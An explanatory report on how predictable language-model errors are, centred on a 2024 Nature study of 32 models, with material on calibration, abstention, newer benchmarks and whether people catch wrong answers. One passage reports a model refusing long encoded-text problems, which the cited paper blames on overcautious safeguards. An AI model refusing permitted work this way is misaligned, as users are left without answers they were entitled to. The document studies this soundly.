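# How predictable are language model errors as instruction tuning and scale change?

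## What it means to predict a model's errors

A language model's errors are predictable to the extent that someone can tell in advance when the model will be wrong. A language model is a program that continues a given text, and chatbots and coding assistants run on such programs. Developers have made these models far more accurate, partly by training larger ones and partly by training them further to follow instructions. Higher accuracy does not necessarily mean that the remaining errors are easier to predict.

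### Base models, instruction tuning and scale

A base model is a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This training does not require its replies to be correct, or even relevant. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If someone asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might describe gravity and relativity instead. Leike's explanation was that GPT-3 treats the request as a passage from some arbitrary web page and predicts how the page would continue.

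Instruction tuning is further training that makes a model answer requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for another set of prompts, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to push the model towards text that the reward model scores highly. Developers have since added automatic checks as a source of reward, such as running tests on the model's code or comparing the result of a calculation with the known answer. Instruction tuning in the broad sense includes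 all of these methods.

When an instruction-tuned model fails, its output often has the same form as a success, so the reader has to find the error. An untuned model's failure can be easier to recognize, as in an example from Ouyang and colleagues. A contractor's prompt defines the word "serendipity" and asks for a sentence that uses it. GPT-3 continued the prompt as though it were a vocabulary worksheet, giving three more definitions, one of them "to be happy with what you have", and repeating the request for a sentence after each. No reader would mistake this for an answer. InstructGPT, at the same size, restated the definition and then wrote about a woman named Lori who moves to a new city and stumbles on the right marketing job. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompt to show a range of tasks but did not cherry-pick the replies.

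Scale is the size of a training run. Researchers measure it in parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), tokens of training text, or total computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) lists the smallest GPT-3 at 350 million parameters and the largest at 175 billion. OpenAI trained both on 300 billion tokens, so the computation rises about 490-fold, from 6.41 × 10²⁰ to 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that tuning used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. Yet contractors preferred the output of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Developers can therefore change scale and tuning separately, and experimenters have to separate them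 to learn which one altered a model's errors.

### Four things one might predict

"Are the errors predictable?" can mean at least four things, and a model may do well on one and badly on another.

A forecaster may use the results of smaller or older models to predict the overall error rate, on a whole test, of a model that nobody has trained yet. This single number is valuable to a company about to pay for a large training run, but it doesn't show which questions the new model will get wrong.

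A user usually wants a narrower prediction of which items (single questions or tasks) a given model will fail. The user can guess from how hard an item looks, or an engineer can train an assessor, a separate program that learns from the model's past successes and failures to estimate the model's chance of success on a new item. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for grading assessors.

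A model's own output can also predict its errors, either through low confidence in an answer or through abstention, when the model gives no answer. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that obtaining the model's confidence requires running it, whereas an assessor can warn of a failure beforehand, so the run can be skipped.

Finally, one can try to predict whether an error will recur on a second attempt. Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Anyone who can repeat the prompt can test for this. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) generally drew at least 30 responses per question to distinguish consistent wrong answers from those that varied between runs. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, asking again won't reveal the error.

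None of these is a property of the model alone. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the point with a definition, which in its simplest form reads

$$Q = \min_{\hat p \in F_b} \mathbb{E}\big[S(\hat p(V \mid i, s, u),\, v)\big].$$

Here *i* is the item, *s* the system and *u* the user; *V* is the outcome before anyone has observed it, and *v* is the outcome that occurs. *F_b* is the set of predictors available for a budget *b*, and *S* is a penalty for forecasts that miss. Unpredictability, *Q*, is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in *F_b* can reach. In the paper's example, six self-driving systems each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. Success for one of them depends only on how winding the road is, so a rule with one input forecasts it well. Two others need a rule that includes both bends and fog, and for another two no simple rule seems to work. A predictor with a larger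 budget might find a pattern even in those two, which is why a model's errors can be hard for its users to predict but fairly easy for an assessor with thousands of graded examples.

Chance sets a lower limit on *Q*. Suppose the penalty is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). If a model succeeds on an item at random 70% of the time, the best possible forecast is 0.7, and its average penalty is still 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

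### Two models that both score 80

Suppose people have ranked 100 questions by difficulty. Model A gets 80 right and fails exactly the 20 hardest. Model B also gets 80 right, but its 20 failures are unrelated to difficulty. The two models would tie on a leaderboard. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to average accuracy because it cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails equally often but at random.

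If a cautious user delegates only the easiest 50 questions, A makes no errors, while B should make about 10 and has roughly a one in eleven million chance of making none. If the user delegates only the hardest 50 instead, A fails 20 and B about 10. A's pattern of errors is therefore preferable only for someone who can tell easy questions from hard ones and can withhold the hard ones.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, describes this dependence on use with a term from software engineering, the operational profile, which lists the demands a user makes on a system and the frequency of each. In the simplest case, the user's failure rate is the sum of the frequencies of the demands that the system fails, so two people running identical software can have quite different failure rates. Model A's failure rate is 0% for a user who sends only the easy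 half, 40% for one who sends only the hard half, and 20% for one who sends everything.

The example assumes that A's failures follow human difficulty perfectly, but real models' failures may not. Zhou and colleagues describe models that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but still make mistakes on sums like 3913 plus 92.

It also leaves open what "anywhere" means for B. B might fail the same 20 scattered items every time, or it might have a one-in-five chance of failing each item on each attempt. The user with 50 easy questions sees about 10 errors in both cases and can tell them apart only by running the questions again. The same 10 errors come back if the failures are fixed, whereas with chance failures only about 2 of them recur and about 8 new ones appear among the other 40 questions. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference as outcome consistency. They run each task several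 times, take the share of successes *p*, and average (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks. Given enough runs, B scores 1 if its failures are fixed and 0.36 if they are due to chance, though its accuracy is the same in both cases.

### Calibration and AUROC

When a model or an assessor attaches a probability to each answer, researchers grade those probabilities in two ways.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The confidence may be a figure the model states in words or one a researcher computes from the model's token probabilities. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 90 are right, it is well calibrated on them; if only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups answers by similar confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its number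 of answers. For example, if the model with 70 right answers also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, the gap for the second group is zero and the error over all 200 is 10 points.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. For example, if a model gives three right answers with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with confidence 0.7 and 0.3, there are six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

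A model can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If model B, which gets 80% of its answers right, reported 80% confidence on every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC would be 0.5 (ties count half by convention), and its confidence wouldn't help a user decide which answers to check. Another model might report 99% confidence on every right answer and 95% on every wrong one. It would be severely overconfident on the wrong answers, but its AUROC would be 1, and a user who learned to check every answer below 97% would catch every error.

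Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents (models that act through tools such as a browser or a database) and asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models, but AUROC improved less consistently. It generally rose on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA, a set of general research and file-handling tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The τ-bench result rests on only 26 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Dropping the faulty tasks alone made most agents look better calibrated, since a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident.

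### A model that always fails is predictable

Zhou and colleagues recall that early language models could not add 20 and 183. The models' performance at addition was highly predictable, and nobody used them for it. Under the definition above, *Q* is 0 both for a model that fails every item and for one that never fails.

The effect also occurs at less extreme success rates. A forecaster who knows only a model's overall success rate *p*, and forecasts *p* for every item, gets an average Brier penalty of *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.16 for a model that is right 80% of the time and about 0.02 for one that is right 2% of the time. The second model looks about eight times as predictable, even though the forecaster doesn't know which items either model will get wrong. This complicates comparisons between older and newer models, because a rise in accuracy from 50% to 80% cuts the penalty from 0.25 to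 0.16 even if nobody has got better at telling which answers are wrong. AUROC avoids this problem because a constant forecast scores 0.5 whatever the success rate.

Predictability is therefore useful only when combined with accuracy. Pacchiardi and colleagues combine the two by fixing the error rate a user will tolerate and counting how many items the user must then withhold from the model. A user who tolerates no errors and can judge questions only by their difficulty can give model A 80 of the 100 questions, but can give none to model B or to a model that always fails. If the user accepts one error in five, A and B are equal again by this measure, because both can take the whole test.

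Nine groups of experiments bear on these predictions, and they differ in what they ask someone to foresee and in who does the foreseeing.

| Experiments | What is to be predicted | Who predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty-two models on tasks graded by human difficulty | Which items a model fails | A user going by difficulty |
| Studies of people's judgement of models | Which items a model fails | Users themselves |
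| Confidence before and after instruction tuning | Whether the model signals its failure | The model, through its confidence |
| Answering or abstaining | Whether the model signals its failure | The model, by giving no answer |
| Repeated attempts at one question | Whether an error recurs | An experimenter with many samples |
| Assessors | Which items a model fails | A separate program |
| Benchmark scores from smaller models | Overall error rate of a future model | A forecaster |
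| Kinds of error across model generations | Error rate of a future model, kind by kind | A forecaster |
| Time horizons | Error rate of a future model at a given task length | A forecaster |

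## Thirty-two models on five tasks graded by human difficulty

A user who gives a language model only easy questions assumes that it errs mainly on hard ones. Zhou and colleagues tested that assumption in a September 2024 *Nature* study. They graded about 9,300 questions by how hard people expect them to be, put each question to 32 models in 15 wordings, and recorded whether each response was correct, wrong or no answer. Accuracy rose with scale and with instruction tuning, but the team found almost no level of difficulty low enough to make errors improbable.

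### Models, questions and scoring

Ten of the models are OpenAI's: four GPT-3 base models, three tuned versions of the largest one, GPT-3.5-turbo, and two 2023 builds of GPT-4. Ten belong to Meta's LLaMA family, seven of them base models and three tuned for chat. The other twelve come from BigScience, an open research collaboration. They are six sizes of the BLOOM base model and a tuned version of each, called BLOOMz.

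OpenAI's models make it hard to separate the effects of scale and tuning. The sample has no tuned versions of the three smaller GPT-3 models, and OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4, so a difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 could come from either scale or tuning. The BLOOM and LLaMA-2 families include nine pairs of base and tuned models with the same size and original training data. Tuning added only about 2% to the computation used to train the largest BLOOM model, so scale cannot explain a difference within a pair. The largest BLOOM pair is an imperfect match because the team had to compress BLOOMz-176b to run it on their own machines. The pairs also cover two styles of tuning. BigScience trained BLOOMz on worked examples of many tasks, while Meta also used human preference ratings for its chat models.

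| Task | Items | Example | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Add 24427 and 7120 | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Make a word from "ngiotuq" | Number of letters |
| City geography | 2,341 | Name the most populous city within 27 km of Toronto | How little known the given city is |
| Science | 1,544 | Multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human ratings |
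| Text transformations | 730 | Put a patient's drugs in alphabetical order | Length of input and output, and number of edits between them |

The 15 wordings imitate how people phrase such requests, and the team drew them from textbooks, exams, scientific papers and the web. They ran every model at temperature zero, so that it always chose the most probable next token. If an answer changes between two wordings, the change therefore comes from the wording and not from random sampling. The study collected about 4.2 million responses, somewhat fewer than the 4.5 million that every combination of item, wording and model would give. Because there were too many to read, the team scored them with pattern-matching rules. They allowed OpenAI's newer models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, up to 1,000 tokens for a sum or an anagram, which gave them more room to work before answering than the other models,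 which were limited to 256 and 72 tokens respectively.

### A difficulty scale from 0 to 100

Zhou and colleagues used a survey to put the tasks on one difficulty scale, since carries and letters are not comparable units. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and recorded how hard people thought sample questions were and how well people answered them. For each task except science, they compared several features that might make a question hard and kept the one that best tracked how hard people expected questions to be. For science, they combined two sets of human ratings that came with the questions. They then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped function with two adjustable constants, to convert each feature into the percentage of people expected to fail.

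The scores that the study gives for three example anagrams imply, after rounding, the curve

$$d(n) = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.376\,(n - 6.96)}},$$

where *n* is the number of letters. Three letters give a difficulty of 18, seven give 50 and sixteen give 97. Each extra letter multiplies the expected odds of failure by about 1.46.

The curve always rises, so it never changes the order of questions within a task, but it does affect comparisons between tasks, which need care. Most participants were not experts, and the three geography questions printed as examples in the study score 92, 93 and 99.9. To plot success against difficulty, the team sorted each task's items into 30 groups of equal size, with about 105 sums or 24 text transformations per group. The easiest group therefore holds the easiest items of its own task, which in geography may still include questions that many people would expect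 to get wrong. An error on one of those is less serious than an error on a three-letter anagram.

### Six indicators

Zhou and colleagues count any response without an answer as an abstention, whether the model declines, explains why it cannot help, or continues the text irrelevantly. They measure accuracy by separating correct responses from all others, and what they call prudence by separating wrong responses from all others, so an abstention counts in the model's favour only for prudence. They compute three quantities for each split and average the resulting six indicators over the five tasks.

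The simplest measures are proportions. If a model gets 60 of 100 responses right, abstains on 10 and gets 30 wrong, its proportion correct is 60% and its proportion not wrong is 70%. A model with 40 right, 50 abstentions and 10 wrong scores 40% and 90%. Besides the six indicators, the study reports the wrong-answer share, which is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions. It is 75% for the first model and 17% for the second. The study calls this share ultracrepidarianism, an old word for giving opinions on things one knows nothing about.

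Prompting stability measures whether a result survives a change of wording. For accuracy it is

$$s_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{right with } p' \mid \text{right with } p) + P(\text{not right with } p' \mid \text{not right with } p)\big],$$

where *p* and *p′* are two wordings of the same question, drawn independently. Suppose a model faces three questions in four wordings each. It gets one question right in all four wordings, another in two, and the last in none. Of its six correct responses, four belong to the question it always gets right and two to the question it gets right half the time, so the chance that another wording is also right is (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/6, or 5/6. The chance for responses that are not right is also 5/6 by symmetry. Since *s_c* can only lie between 0.5 and 1, the team stretches it to run from 0 to 100, and this model scores 67. The stretched score has a convenient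 reading. It is the variance of the questions' success rates as a percentage of μ(1 − μ), the largest variance possible when the overall success rate is μ. A model whose every question succeeds in half its wordings scores 0, and one for which wording never matters scores 100.

Difficulty concordance measures how closely success follows a step, with every answer right up to some difficulty and every answer wrong beyond it. The reported score is 100*x*/(*x* + 1). When success declines along a logistic curve, *x* is the curve's steepest slope. A slope of 1 gives 50, a slope of 3 gives 75, and a perfect step, whose slope is infinite, gives 100.

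Concordance differs from correlation, and the study's argument depends on the difference. Model A from the earlier example fails exactly the hardest 20 of 100 questions, so if the questions are sorted by difficulty into ten equal groups, A gets everything right in the eight easiest and nothing right in the other two. A hypothetical model C has a success rate that falls by five points per group, from 95% in the easiest to 50% in the hardest. C has a perfect rank correlation of −1 between difficulty and success, while A's is only −0.70 because its eight perfect groups tie. Yet A has perfect concordance and C has little. A cautious user would much prefer A, because C gets one in twenty of even the easiest questions wrong, so its answers need checking at every level of difficulty.

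### What scale changed and what tuning changed

In the study, real models looked more like C than A. All of them succeeded less often as difficulty rose, and Zhou and colleagues report high correlations in every case except BLOOM on addition. People can therefore use their own sense of difficulty to guess where a model will do better or worse, but not to find questions whose answers need no checking. Even at the lowest difficulty, no LLaMA model reached 60% correct, with science scores reduced to account for lucky guesses. GPT-4 came closest to being dependable over a range of difficulty, with nearly perfect results on science questions up to medium difficulty.

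Newer and larger models gained most on questions of medium or high difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on these, with no clear improvement on easy questions. The authors tentatively suggest that developers train on increasingly difficult material and aim for higher benchmark scores, which a model can reach without getting all the easy questions right. They did not test this explanation.

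Abstention is easier to see in the nine pairs and the base models whose training compute is known. Tuned models abstained much less than base models and gave many more wrong answers, but also more right ones. Scale also raised the proportion correct, but the proportion wrong did not fall, and among base models it rose considerably. Larger base models were thus more likely to give an answer, right or wrong. Across both groups, the wrong-answer share increased with compute.

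Abstention rarely became more frequent as questions got harder, so it was not a reliable warning of errors. In a few cases, such as the last three GPT models on anagrams, geography and science, abstention and difficulty were weakly related. Elsewhere, abstention either didn't change with difficulty or rose a little and then levelled off. People didn't make up for the missing warnings, since participants in the study's second survey often accepted wrong answers as correct.

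Tuned models' performance clearly varied less when prompts were reworded. GPT-3's largest base model could do some easy sums and anagrams, but only with certain wordings. OpenAI's tuned models were much more consistent across wordings, while LLaMA's chat models improved less. Some sensitivity remained at every level of difficulty, and a wording that helped on hard questions could do worse than average on easy ones. A user who chooses a prompt by testing it on hard questions may therefore get more errors on easy ones.

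Difficulty concordance for accuracy was lower in the tuned models than in the base models, and the most capable model in each family did no better on this measure than its smaller relatives. However, a model that fails everything also fits a step function, with the drop at the bottom of the difficulty scale, so some of the base models' concordance may reflect their low accuracy. The absence of a range of easy questions that models reliably get right is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on comparing models with very different accuracy.

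### When a non-answer counts as prudence

The study's best-known result is the shift from abstaining to answering wrongly, but part of that shift comes from how abstention is defined. When a base model continues a prompt instead of answering it, as GPT-3 did with "serendipity", Zhou and colleagues count the output as abstention, along with "I don't know". They acknowledge that base models' abstentions tended to be of this kind. Instruction tuning removes these accidental abstentions whether or not it makes the model more prone to guessing.

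To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a base model responds to 100 questions with 10 right answers, 15 wrong ones and 75 irrelevant continuations, and its tuned version gives 45 right answers, 50 wrong ones and 5 abstentions. Wrong answers rise from 17% to 91% of the responses that aren't right. But the tuned model also gives nearly four times as many answers, and a slightly higher share of them are right, 47% compared with 40%.

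Whether that is a loss depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *k* points, the base model scores 10 − 15*k* and the tuned model scores 45 − 50*k*. The tuned model scores higher when *k* is below 1 and lower when *k* is above 1. Someone brainstorming cat names and a nurse checking a dose could therefore reasonably disagree about which model is more reliable.

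The objection weakens the claim that tuning made models less cautious, because the untuned models often weren't being cautious in the first place. The practical observation still holds, since fluent wrong answers are harder to spot than other failures. The objection also hardly applies to comparisons between two tuned models, and GPT-4 abstained less than GPT-3.5-turbo although both routinely answer questions. In the study, tuned models' abstentions were more often admissions of ignorance, which is desirable, but these were too few and too irregular to make up for the overall decline in abstentions.

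Current models raise the same problem of interpretation. *Relay-Bench* (2026), a test of long reasoning chains, collected 90 responses from three models and found a readable final answer in only 50. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the fewest readable answers, but only one of them was wrong, the best record of the three. The paper suggests that this model has a stronger incentive to avoid making things up. However, among the longest problems, it also stopped on every one that contained encoded text and returned a refusal code, which the paper attributes to overcautious safeguards. When a safety filter stops a response, it raises the share of responses that are not wrong, even though the model has not judged whether it knows the answer.

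### Criticism and informal replies

The models were old by the time the paper appeared. Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected reactions from four academics on the day of publication. Three welcomed the method but pointed to missing models, above all OpenAI's o1, which had come out two weeks earlier. OpenAI trained o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before its final answer. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid noted that *Nature* had received the manuscript in June 2023. He tried the paper's example prompts by hand on o1-preview and saw a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed. Zhou and colleagues list the absence of reasoning techniques and external tools as a limitation, which is serious for addition because a calculator removes the problem.

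Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia objected to the choice of tasks. He argued that anagrams, long sums and distances between cities are especially hard for language models, and that few people use a chatbot for them. The objection has some merit for anagrams, because models read tokens that usually span several letters, so a puzzle that looks trivial to a person may not be trivial for a model. But the text transformations resemble office work, and both GPT and LLaMA models also failed easy items there.

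Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues replied to the point about newer models with examples in an online document. In one pair, o1-preview unscrambles "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but answers "mummy" for "myyum", where the solution is "yummy". These anagrams score about 99 and 32 on the curve above. The document contains similar pairs for o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. It also shows the o1 models spending between 50 and more than 140 seconds on some of the hardest questions before giving a wrong answer.

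These are anecdotes, as is Haya Coll's trial of the prompts. The authors looked for pairs in which the model succeeded on a hard item and failed on an easy one, and anyone who looks long enough will find such a pair in a model with even a small error rate. The examples establish that o1-preview was not a model A, but not how often it failed on easy items or whether it failed less often than GPT-4.

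### Difficulty and errors in models of 2025 and 2026

Measuring the six indicators on newer models would settle much of this. The study's questions, wordings and scoring code are public, but nobody appears to have published the indicators for reasoning models or for any model released since 2024. Some newer tests grade their questions by difficulty in other ways, but most of them count a missing answer as a failure, so they provide evidence about accuracy and almost none about prudence.

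Difficulty still predicts errors when a test is hard enough. In *BEYONDBENCH*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) generated fresh problems for 101 models and graded the tasks by how fast the work grows with the size of the problem, from simple arithmetic up to puzzles such as Sudoku. Accuracy fell sharply as the tasks got harder, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56% on the hardest set. Without tools, GPT-5's overall accuracy was about 17% lower, and that of the small GPT-5-nano was about 44% lower. Success rates fell just as clearly with difficulty in *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate computers under conflicting demands. GPT-6 Astra passed 35% of the tasks labelled easy, 28% of the medium ones and 19% of the hard ones.

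Accuracy falls less with human-graded difficulty on tests that models have nearly mastered. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) built engineering problems from 150 templates and had experts grade each template as easy, intermediate or advanced. All eleven models scored lower on advanced templates than on easy ones, but by as little as 0.6 percentage points, and the gap was statistically significant under the main test only for gpt-oss-20b, the weakest model. The five best models still scored 94% to 98% on advanced templates. The number of intermediate results that a solution required predicted errors somewhat better than the experts' labels did. Each additional result raised the odds of a wrong answer by about a fifth, with all models pooled. Most errors that experts examined were calculation slips, which can happen in any long derivation, however simple its ideas. The errors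 that became more common beyond the easy level were conceptual.

*HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more surprising result on logic puzzles. The researchers started with 228 short puzzles written in Chinese by undergraduates trained in logic. AI agents rewrote these into a harder set, Base, whose items each have several sub-questions, and then into a much harder set, Hard. Some sub-questions in Base ask for every arrangement that the rules allow, or for the number of arrangements. The researchers classed the correct answer as large if it listed more than 6 cases or was a count above 12, and compared error rates between large and smaller answers.

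| Model | Seeds, % right | Base, % of sub-questions right | Base, % of items fully right | Hard, % right without tools | Error rate on large answers ÷ error rate on small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.8 | 92.6 | 77.6 | 13.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.5 | 88.9 | 74.2 | 15.6 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.6 | 81.6 | 57.9 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 87.0 | 82.9 | 52.5 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.9 | 81.2 | 51.8 | 9.3 | about 1 |
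| GLM-5.3 | 87.3 | 67.2 | 45.6 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 85.8 | 73.2 | 44.6 | 5.0 | 1.9 |

Most models erred more often when the answer was large, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol erred less often. If larger answers meant harder questions, these two models, the strongest, would be making more of their mistakes on the easier questions, an extreme form of the pattern in the *Nature* study.

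That reading is doubtful because size here means the size of the correct answer, and nobody asked people which questions they found harder. A puzzle with 200 solutions may need only one multiplication, while one with three may require applying every rule correctly. The large and small answers also belong to different sub-questions, which may differ in other respects. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 translated the puzzles into formal logic to produce the answer key. A human expert checked the translations for shared misreadings, but any that remained would favour these two models over the other five. GLM-5.3 ran out of output space without a readable answer in 99 of its 585 attempts at Base. If this happened more often on large answers, part of its ratio of 2.3 comes from unfinished answers rather than wrong reasoning.

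The two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, did slightly better on Base than on the seeds when single questions are counted. Their fall from about 88% to about 76% comes entirely from the rule that an item counts only if every sub-question is right. The other five models did worse even on single questions. All seven scored far lower on Hard. For the two leaders, accuracy stays roughly level, near 90% rather than 100%, over a considerable range of difficulty and drops steeply somewhere beyond it. This is closer to model A's step than anything in the 2024 results. Letting the models write and run code raised the best score on Hard to 56%, so tools shift the drop but don't eliminate it.

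Little work since has directly tested the claim that gains fall mostly on hard items. In *CLASHarness*, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 4 points on easy tasks and 5 on hard ones. Relative to GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, these are gains of about 12% and 37%, which would fit the claim. But each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the difference could be noise.

Errors on easy questions have not disappeared. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) tests models on a guessing game in which players narrow down *N* articles through yes-or-no questions. Claude Opus 5's ability to tell candidates apart did not decline as *N* grew, and it lost mostly through wrong answers to individual questions. With only 16 candidates, an answering error occurred in 62.5% of its games, while five other leading models made none.

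Some of the apparent failures on easy questions may be due to faulty answer keys. On the *HyperLogic* seeds, all seven models scored between 84% and 90% although they differ widely in ability, as one would expect if some seeds were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues cite an audit of an older logic benchmark, FOLIO, which found that 42.5% of the formal translations were incorrect and that correcting them changed models' measured accuracy by 11 to 23 points. But even after Vendrow (2024), in *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability*, revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to minimize mistakes and ambiguity, the best models of that year still failed some elementary math word problems.

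Asking only one question per topic also misses failures. Gull and colleagues gave every model 15 versions of each engineering problem template, with different numbers in each version. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 98.8% overall but solved all 15 versions of only 90% of the templates. For gpt-oss-20b the figures were 81% and 31%. No model failed all 15 versions of more than five templates, so one success or failure on a problem is weak evidence of how a model will do on the next version. If DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's errors were spread evenly, it would have solved every version of only about 83% of the templates. Its errors therefore cluster somewhat, and it is more reliable on some types of problem than its average suggests.

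Showing that such a type is safe takes many trials. If a model makes no errors in *n* independent attempts, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. For the 105 sums in one of the *Nature* study's groups, that limit is nearly 3%. Lowering it to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 sums without a mistake. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that capable models' failures were systematic on some elementary mathematics problems with adjustable numbers. By concentrating on the versions most likely to fail, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs than with uniform sampling.

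## Whether people can tell where a model will fail

Few users will test a model on 3,000 sums before trusting it with addition. Most use their own judgement to decide whether to give the model a question and whether to believe its answer. In experiments, people often make mistakes in both decisions. They do best when they can check an answer without solving the problem themselves.

### Accepting wrong answers

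Zhou and colleagues ran a second survey to find out whether people can catch a model's errors. Participants, most of them not experts, marked model outputs from the study's five tasks as correct, wrong or an abstention, or said they were unsure. The researchers focused on one mistake, accepting a wrong answer as correct, because a user who makes it has no reason to look further.

According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*, participants typically accepted between 10% and 40% of wrong answers. The true rate may be higher, because Zhou and colleagues describe their plotted figure as a share of all outputs that gave an answer, right or wrong. For example, if half of a model's answers are wrong, and participants wrongly accept 20% of all its answers, they accept 40% of the wrong ones.

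The models made more errors on hard questions. Participants could recognize that these questions were hard, but did not reject the models' answers to them more often.

A safe region consists of questions on which the model rarely errs and people catch most of its errors. Zhou and colleagues found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, and they attribute it to how easily people can check those answers. To check an anagram, a person only has to compare letters. "Mummy" cannot be the solution to "myyum" because it has three m's and the puzzle has two. The same comparison works for a long word that the person could not have unscrambled. Most people have to redo a sum to check it, which is quick with few carries and tedious with many. A question about the largest city within 27 km of Toronto contains nothing to check the answer against.

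In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on familiar subjects. One relied partly on its tone: "I feel like that was a weird way to say it". But tone is a poor guide if a chatbot sounds the same when it is wrong. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a test of several chatbots on 250 health questions. They answered with consistent confidence and refused only twice.

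### Explanations and displayed confidence

Newer models often present their reasoning along with the answer, which could help a reader find a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using answers from DeepSeek R1, which writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. They gave 125 high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most of the participants could follow the problems but not solve them. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

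| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted, % | Wrong answers accepted, % |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 54 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75 | 54 |
| Summary of the trace | 66 | 51 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74 | 58 |
| Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures only partly support this. Traces raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 points and didn't change their acceptance of wrong ones, so they seem to have helped a little. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two rows could easily be chance, including the apparent benefit of showing both sides. It is clearer that people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers whatever they saw.

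Knowing the subject made more difference than the explanation did. When participants saw only the answer, those who said they already knew the solution judged 80% of cases correctly. The others judged about 47% correctly, slightly worse than chance.

Explanations helped much more in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where people saw an AI's predictions while answering questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. When the prediction was wrong, people reached the right answer 27.5% of the time if they saw only the prediction, and 47.5% of the time if they also saw an explanation written by a language model. With explanations, they also followed correct predictions more often, and their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. One possible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check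 each step of the explanation against the text. A physics derivation is much harder to check for someone who doesn't know the physics. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

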